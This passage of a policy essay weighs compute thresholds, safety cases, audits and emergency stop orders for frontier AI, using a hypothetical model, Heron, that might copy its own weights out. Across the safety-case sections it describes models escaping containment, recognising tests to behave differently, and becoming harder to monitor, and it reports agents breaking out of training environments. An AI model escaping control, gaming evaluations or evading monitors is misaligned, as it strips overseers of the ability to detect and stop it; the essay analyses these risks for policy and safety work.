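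*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the thresholds covers the computing power used when a model runs. A model often does much better when it works on a problem for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Tarn's trillion-parameter model could write a billion tokens of reasoning with 2 × 10^21 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the number in a 10^26-operation training run. A customer could use a thousand times the usual computing power on a single hard problem without changing the model's legal status.

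Developers made this extra effort far more useful by using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. SB 53 counts the operations, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one used in the original run. The formula also fits this stage badly, because the model generates many attempts at each task and developers may discard some without using them to adjust the weights.

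Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are far from the frontier, while some dangerous models may fall below it.

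Legislators know the thresholds will become outdated, but they have given officials very different powers to change them. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition.

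The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds but never lower them. That would keep the number of regulated companies manageable. But better algorithms make models below the thresholds more dangerous, and the official couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them.

### Deciding whom to examine

A compute threshold used as a filter can make mistakes without doing much damage. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some tests and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, officials can still designate that model individually if the law allows it, as the EU's does. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Giving officials the power to designate models addresses much of that objection.

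The evidence supports this use of compute. It still lets officials identify most of the companies able to advance the frontier, early enough to question them before a model exists. Even sympathetic researchers cited in *Beyond Training* accept that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release.

A filter should also be set low, since including a model imposes only a modest burden. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered all of the roughly eighteen models in Epoch AI's May 2026 count, while the American threshold covered three and left out GPT-5. Officials could give most of the eighteen a short examination and reserve the demanding tests for those with worrying results.

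### Deciding what to forbid

Errors in a computing threshold are far more serious when crossing it is itself the offence. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10^25 operations. About eighteen models had already passed that level by May, and most of them have not caused anything close to a catastrophe. A developer could also stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and make up the difference with better data, distillation or more computing power when the model is used.

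According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training limit works only if advanced models require large clusters of chips that somebody monitors, and if every model that developers can train below the limit is safe. Nobody knows how high the limit can be before some models below it are unsafe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that proposals for an international agreement would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations, a thousandfold difference.

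A ban on large training runs would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half could still have emerged if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips. Supporters of a ban can reply, citing Gundlach and colleagues, that a method discovered with little compute may bring large gains only in a very large run, which the ban would prevent. The limit could then stay effective for longer, but it would not help if the improvements still available under it were enough to make a smaller model dangerous.

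A fixed number of operations is a poor choice for a permanent definition of reckless development. If legislators set the limit at 10^25 and the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, they would have to lower the limit to 10^23 within two years to keep forbidding the same abilities. The EU's rules for ordinary general-purpose models begin at 10^23. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, legislators would have about four years to make the same change. A fixed limit makes more sense for a short emergency pause, when legislators want a rule that developers can follow immediately and have no time to agree on tests.

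## Requiring developers to prove safety first

A developer knows far more about its own model than legislators can write into a statute. A law could therefore require the developer to explain why its next step is safe, and forbid that step until someone accepts the explanation, rather than set a threshold of computing operations or a list of abilities. Engineers call such an explanation, together with its evidence, a safety case. Going ahead without an accepted safety case would count as reckless, even if nothing went wrong.

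A safety-case law reverses the usual burden of proof. Under a fault standard, a prosecutor has to show that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, took a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under a safety-case law, Tarn has to show that the risk is acceptably small, so doubt counts against Tarn instead of the prosecutor. If Tarn's safety team could not tell whether the chance of an attack was 0.5% or 0.005%, a prosecutor would struggle to convict the company under a fault standard, but the company would also struggle to get a safety case accepted. The offence under a safety-case law would be easy to prove, because a court would only have to decide whether Tarn had an accepted safety case and kept to its terms. As with a compute limit, engineers would know in advance whether their work was legal.

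In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed about 100 people, the US Congress made a similar change to drug law by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. AI companies have mostly released products first and fixed the problems afterwards. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Drug companies can try a medicine on a few volunteers, and regulators have decades of experience in judging the results, but AI developers have no equally reliable trial for loss of control.

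### From oil platforms to AI

Safety cases grew out of the licensing of British nuclear plants after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. They spread to the oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea platform in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought operators had relied too much on detailed government rules and inspections. He recommended requiring each operator to show that it had found and controlled the major hazards on its platform. From November 1995, a platform could operate in British waters only if the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, had accepted its safety case.

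Aircraft makers also have to satisfy a regulator before an airliner carries passengers, though much of that process involves meeting detailed technical standards rather than presenting a safety case. British military aviation did adopt safety cases.

Researchers proposed the method for advanced AI in a series of papers in 2024. In March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, which sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. In April, Akash Wasil, Clymer and others proposed "affirmative safety", under which the developer of a high-risk system would have to show that its activities kept risks below limits set by a regulator. The developer would need technical evidence, such as how the model behaves, what researchers can see of its inner workings and how the developer trained it. It would also need evidence about the company, including its security, safety culture and emergency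 plans, so a well-behaved model would not be enough if the staff were careless.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, was more cautious, recommending that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, fund research, and consider using the cases later to judge whether companies comply with regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases part of its research programme in the same year and began publishing sketches of what they might contain.

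### How the argument fits together

The top claim of a safety case specifies the system, the setting, the harm, the period and the level of risk. The developer breaks this claim into sub-claims, supports each with evidence such as test results or inspection records, and argues that if all the sub-claims are true, the top claim is too. A critic can attack the case by showing that some of the evidence is poor or by describing a situation in which every sub-claim is true but the top claim is false.

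Suppose that Tarn has built a new model, Heron, and wants 300 of its engineers to use it for six months to write code. The main worry is that Heron might copy its own weights out of the company, after which nobody could reliably shut it down. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | What Tarn asserts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | During six months of use by 300 engineers, there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that Heron gets its weights out | The four claims below |
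| Claim 1 | Tarn knows the realistic routes out | Outside specialists drew up their own list and found nothing new |
| Claim 2 | If Heron tries to escape, Tarn's safeguards will stop it | In 200 contained tests, Tarn told Heron to try as hard as it could, and every attempt failed |
| Claim 3 | Heron is unlikely to try | Tests of its behaviour, and a search of its training records |
| Claim 4 | The other claims will stay true | Tarn will withdraw Heron if it retrains the model, gives it new tools or finds a broken safeguard |

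The argument is that Heron can escape only if it tries and the attempt succeeds, so Tarn can multiply the two probabilities. But from 200 failed attempts, Tarn can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of such attempts would succeed. To show that the chance of escape is below 1 in 10,000, Tarn would also have to show that the chance of Heron trying is below about 1 in 150. Behavioural tests can hardly show that, since Heron may act differently when it recognises a test.

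The calculation also assumes that Heron gets only one attempt. With a 1.5% chance of escaping per attempt, it would have a 53% chance over 50 attempts. So the case depends on Tarn's staff shutting Heron down after its first failed attempt. In June 2026, OpenAI staff looked into an alert about escaped agents and let the run continue. A reviewer who knew this would want evidence of how Tarn's staff respond to alarms, perhaps from unannounced drills, but Tarn's table includes no such evidence.

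Claim 4 is there because a safety case covers only one use of a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which re-examines AI safety cases from the standpoint of older safety engineering, defines a safety case as being about safety "in a given context". Tarn would need a new case if it sold Heron to the public, because some customers might want the model to do harm.

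### Four reasons to believe a model is safe

The simplest argument, which Clymer and colleagues call inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers already make such arguments. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". In November 2024, AISI and the research group GovAI published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It involves listing ways an attacker might use the model, working out which skills each would need, and testing the model for those skills. Inability arguments depend on tests that can miss an ability, and they no longer hold once a model has that ability.

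The next kind of argument is control, in which the developer accepts that the model could be dangerous and relies on safeguards to stop it. Claim 2 in Tarn's case is an argument of this kind. In January 2025, AISI and Redwood Research published a sketch of a control argument, with Tomek Korbak as lead author. It concerns an AI agent that might smuggle sensitive data out of the company using it. One team plays a hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards another team built. The developer then has to argue that the attacking team was at least as good at this as the real model would be, which gets harder as models overtake the people testing them.

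A developer that cannot rely on safeguards has to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but would not. Buhl and others at AISI sketched such a case in May 2025. It relied on debate, a training method in which two AI systems criticise each other's answers so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes. They listed many problems that researchers would have to solve before anyone could use the case. This argument is the least developed of the three, but it may be the only one available for a superintelligent system.

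Clymer and colleagues add a fourth possibility, deference, in which people accept the judgment of AI advisers they have good reason to trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. The review might catch errors, but a regulator should give it little weight, because the assessment is meant partly to establish whether Claude can be trusted.

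### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the paper, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard.

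*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. A team must document how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

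On 18 November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release. A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI will stop training or withhold the model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

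During research, OpenAI relies mainly on safeguards to control the model, because it does not think that training alone can yet make a model safe. Once staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour. The company's argument that the model is safe then becomes much harder to test, because it depends less on safeguards that OpenAI can test by attacking them.

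Monitoring supports the argument at every stage, and there is some evidence of how well it works. When an agent got out of a training environment on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Those changes would help only if the monitors detected the problem. Monitors depend partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and former OpenAI safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI seems to share the concern. On 30 November it proposed that the first safety check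 shared by all developers should be about how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*).

These documents explain how OpenAI prepares and reviews a case, but an outsider would need the case itself to judge whether a particular model is safe. Anthropic publishes more of its argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on what its risk reports must contain and how outsiders review them. The August report does not use the name, but its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, is built like a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, which include all three of the main arguments:

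- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden (inability).
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely (trustworthiness).
- If a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe (control).

The report also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. The reviewers said they were more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion, but only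 because of evidence that had appeared since the release, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Under a law that required proof first, a regulator reading the research argument before release would have had grounds to reject it, and Anthropic would have had to wait and gather better evidence. Supporters can say that the law would have worked as intended, because the company had not proved its case, while critics can say that it would have held back a model that turned out to be safe. Both are right, so a legislature has to decide whether it would rather risk delaying safe models or releasing unsafe ones.

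Later reviews have had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed up four outside assessors to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz welcomes this but argues that the assessors are getting less access than Sam Altman had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

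### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the deaths. He called the production of the Nimrod safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". The people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified,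 and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports.

Something similar could easily happen with AI. METR was open about relying on a few uneventful weeks of public use. Those weeks were real evidence, as were the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, but a safe record does little to rule out a rare failure, or harm from a model that has not yet had a good opportunity to cause it.

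A safety case can also describe a system that differs from the real one. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in a system used by contractors, covering 133 million exchanges, and it downgraded a verdict it had published in February (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Unlike BAE, Anthropic reported the gap itself, but anyone who had accepted the February verdict had relied on a false assumption. An inspector therefore needs to check the working system as well as the safety case, and a law should cancel acceptance automatically when a safeguard is found to be missing.

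Haddon-Cave recommended calling the document a "risk case" and keeping it short, so that its authors would look for danger instead of defending a conclusion. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has similarly criticized safety cases in general, because people told to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a second team write the opposing case. OpenAI's dissenting report follows the same idea, although its author also works for OpenAI.

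### Who judges the case, and how sure they must be

A company's own leaders can understand its systems and act quickly, but the company loses money when they refuse to go ahead. They also control the careers of the people who bring them bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and colleagues dispute this and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The dispute does not appear to have been about a particular safety case, but the dismissals could still discourage someone whose job is to write a dissenting report.

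A public regulator would have no shares in the companies to protect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that even if the US government ran AGI development itself, Congress should create a board of technical experts with legal power to stop a training run, and the people who measure the risk should be separate from those who manage it. The same separation would make sense for private companies. It would be harder to find enough experts who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies for work. Licensed auditors could do some of the checking, but having an independent adviser did not prevent the failures in the Nimrod safety case.

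Whoever judges the case also needs to know how convincing it must be. In an ordinary civil trial, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. That standard would be far too low here, because a developer could proceed despite a 49% chance that its argument for avoiding a catastrophe was wrong. The required confidence should rise with the size of the possible harm. It is also easy to overestimate how much confidence a long argument provides. If Tarn's top claim depends on all four sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer can be only about 81% sure of all four, assuming they are independent. To be 99% sure of all four, the reviewer would need to be about 99.75% sure of each.

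Separate arguments for the same claim can support it more strongly together than any one of them does alone. In its August report, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, hidden misalignment. It judges that each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a model is as likely to be misaligned as safe. A safe model always passes each of four checks, while a misaligned one independently passes each check a third of the time. If the model passes all four, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 1 in 82.

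But suppose a tenth of misaligned models hide their aims well enough to pass every check. A model that passes four checks then has a 1 in 10 chance of being misaligned. A judge should therefore ask what single mistake could make all the evidence misleading. METR raised this kind of problem in its March review. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

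### Before training or only before use

A safety case required only before release would not have covered the internal prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a sufficiently capable model could escape or manipulate its overseers before training ends. A law meant to prevent loss of control therefore needs to require a safety case before training begins.

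Proving safety before training is difficult because the model does not yet exist to be tested. A developer cannot show what the model will be unable to do or how it will behave. It can only show that its containment is strong and estimate the rest from smaller models. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards (OpenAI). If abilities appear suddenly as models grow, results from smaller runs may be falsely reassuring.

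A regulator could reduce that danger by accepting a safety case for only one stage of development at a time. Hastings-Woodhouse wants formal checkpoints, with a new safety case before each stage. Checkpoints could follow growth in effective compute, which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms. She reports that in 2025 OpenAI's policy called for tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two checkpoints. More checkpoints mean less untested progress between them, but also more delay, and reviewers may start to approve routine cases without reading them carefully.

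### If no developer can make the case

How much a safety-case law would forbid depends on how capable the model is. Developers can probably make a convincing inability case for most AI products, which are far from the frontier. For the most capable models in use today, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe is low, though a strict regulator might still have rejected the written argument. The law would in effect ban superintelligence for now, because inability would be false by definition for a system much more intelligent than its overseers, safeguards designed by people might not hold, and nobody has a reliable way to show that such a system is trustworthy.

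Supporters of a prohibition would accept that result. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement similarly demands broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that even a government racing its rivals should be ready to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if it cannot do so safely.

OpenAI publicly supports part of this requirement. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for a legal duty for developers to demonstrate that they have effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and writes that safety standards should take priority if they conflict with faster progress. According to a paraphrase by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary,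 but that enforcing formal safety standards will require wider measures, including international coordination. Neither has committed OpenAI to waiting indefinitely if no safety case is ever good enough.

Others would reject a rule that no developer can meet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance if very powerful AI arrived within about four years. He thought safety researchers might do more good by reducing the largest risks and telling the public honestly how much risk remained. Bostrom's argument about the harms of delay also applies to such a rule.

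Greenblatt's prediction may well be right, but it is about what companies will do when nobody forces them to stop. A law would force them to, and would give them a strong commercial reason to pay for the missing research. The law might still fail if the research proved impossible, or if development moved to a country without such a law.

After the Piper Alpha disaster, British regulators let oil platforms keep running while their operators wrote safety cases. Operators had to submit their cases by November 1993 and could keep working until November 1995 while the regulator examined them. A legislature could adopt a similar practical compromise for AI, giving models already in use a grace period but requiring an accepted safety case before any larger training run. However, the oil operators already knew how to make a platform safer, and two years was enough for them to show it.

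## Government tests, outside audits and stop orders

A safety-case law forbids development until someone accepts the developer's argument. Most of the AI safety bills in the US Congress instead let development continue unless an official intervenes. Under these bills, a developer breaks the law by skipping a required test or audit, or by defying an order to stop. As with a safety-case law, a violation would be much easier to prove than recklessness in the criminal-law sense. But a developer could complete every required step and still build something very dangerous. How well such a law works depends on the quality of the tests and on whether officials are willing to use their power.

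### What binds developers now

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, large developers must also include independent assessments in their safety frameworks and update the frameworks every year. The law does not require state approval before a model is released, and the attorney general can punish violations only with fines.

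New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and adds a state office to oversee developers. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the three laws "closely related". None of them appears to let an official halt a model because it is dangerous.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to test a general-purpose model itself and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a company that refuses. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. These measures can take a model off the European market, but they would not shut down a prototype running inside a company's offices in California.

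President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews are voluntary, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. Ten days after the order, the government used a separate power, export controls, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

California may soon go further. On 18 November Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under his plan, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on legislation.

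### Tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make federal testing compulsory. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start standardised tests, some of them classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". It also covers serious harm to civil liberties and competition, which would be much harder to test for in a laboratory.

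The department is a sensible choice, because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and its staff are used to secret, dangerous work. But the bill would only require developers to take part in the tests. It sets no passing score and gives no official the power to forbid a release because of the results.

Suppose the department tested Heron, the model built by the hypothetical developer Tarn, and found it was good at escaping from sealed computer systems. Tarn could still release Heron, as long as it had handed over everything the department asked for. The bill would give Congress much better evidence for a later law, but it would not by itself stop a reckless developer.

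### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, relies mainly on private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a second kind of auditor, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the government.

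The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the licensed auditor judges whether its safety practices are good enough. If Tarn wrote a weak framework and followed it perfectly, it could pass the first audit and fail the second.

An organisation that wanted a licence would have to describe its tests and methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the process for a very large developer then works like this:

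1. The auditor examines the company, with access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
3. The auditor has seven more days to judge whether those corrections are adequate.
4. If the auditor ever concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

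The process covers models that a company uses only internally, so it would apply to prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The government receives the report at the same time as the company, so the company cannot persuade the auditor to soften it before the government sees it.

Under the bill, a company could release a model without the auditor's approval. The bill sets fines for refusing to hire an auditor, withholding records or hiding the results, but none for releasing a model despite a damning report. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but if a company ignored the report, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order.

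### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or safeguards.

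Suppose the Secretary decides that Heron is about to become such a danger.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The Secretary warns Tarn and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time |
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four committees of Congress |
| 10 | Tarn's last chance to ask for a hearing |
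| 40 | If Tarn asked on day 10, deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Tarn could also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. A final order needs written findings, and each renewal needs new findings based on the facts at the time.

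Tarn could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn it for being "arbitrary, capricious" or unlawful, but not merely because they would have assessed the risk differently. Before a final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims, so the Secretary could halt Heron for up to 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence.

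These deadlines seem reasonable for a real emergency. The order would also cover models that Tarn made by modifying Heron or later trained largely on Heron's outputs, so Tarn couldn't evade it by renaming a slightly altered copy. If Tarn had already published Heron's weights, though, the order would do little, because it would bind Tarn and anyone who knowingly worked with Tarn, but not a stranger who had downloaded the model.

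### Other proposals

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the revised bill would create an Office of AI Security, fine companies over near misses, guarantee that licensed auditors could work inside the companies they check, and make federal rules a minimum for the states. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

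On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes required safety frameworks, outside checks and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the outline, states could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still writing the bill, so it is too early to know who would decide what counts as serious and immediate, or how a company could appeal.

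Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. A company spokesperson said it represents proposals Anthropic has been making to lawmakers since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above roughly the same limits as in the FRONTIER Act. That harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

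Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Any law that names one narrow ground for blocking a model and rules out all others could have this effect. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same problem, because its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

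| Proposal | Who examines the model | When officials could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | If the developer refuses to take part |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Auditors hired by the developer | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Imminent risk from one of three causes |
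| California's recommendations | Independent testers | An emergency |

None of these is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. A week earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing their own safety bill.

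### Licences, and what happens when time runs out

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a much stricter model bill in 2024, which Congress did not adopt. It would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into levels of concern, and developers of the most worrying systems would have needed a permit before going ahead. The bill also included hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers, according to thezvi's *RTFB*. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal with the danger themselves.

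The main advantage of a licence is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an emergency. If the agency is unsure about Heron or hasn't finished its work, Tarn has to wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn could continue in either case. The disadvantage is that a slow or timid agency would also hold back harmless models, and officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

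Legislators often try to prevent delay by setting a deadline after which the applicant may go ahead without an answer. Under American drug law after 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was later found to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, thought the evidence was poor. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the agency had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

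A similar deadline for AI could easily expire before the reviewers finished. METR took 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and still had a wide range of possible answers. A 60-day deadline would have passed more than two weeks before METR finished.

The FRONTIER Act has different gaps. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so a company might not need a licensed auditor until 18 months after the bill passed, or later if licensing was slow. If the Under Secretary never licensed an auditor, the duty would never begin. Even once the duty applied, a company could release several models between six-monthly reports unless the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment.

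A legislature could reduce these risks without requiring a licence for every model. It could allow a developer to release an ordinary update if no decision is made by the deadline, but require a decision before the release of a model clearly more capable than any before it. The deadline should also be paused while the developer is answering questions, because otherwise Tarn could gain from replying slowly.

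### Waiting for an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order based on a risk, before any harm occurs. But the risk must be imminent and very large, and the early signs of losing control of a model may not point to a risk that meets either condition.

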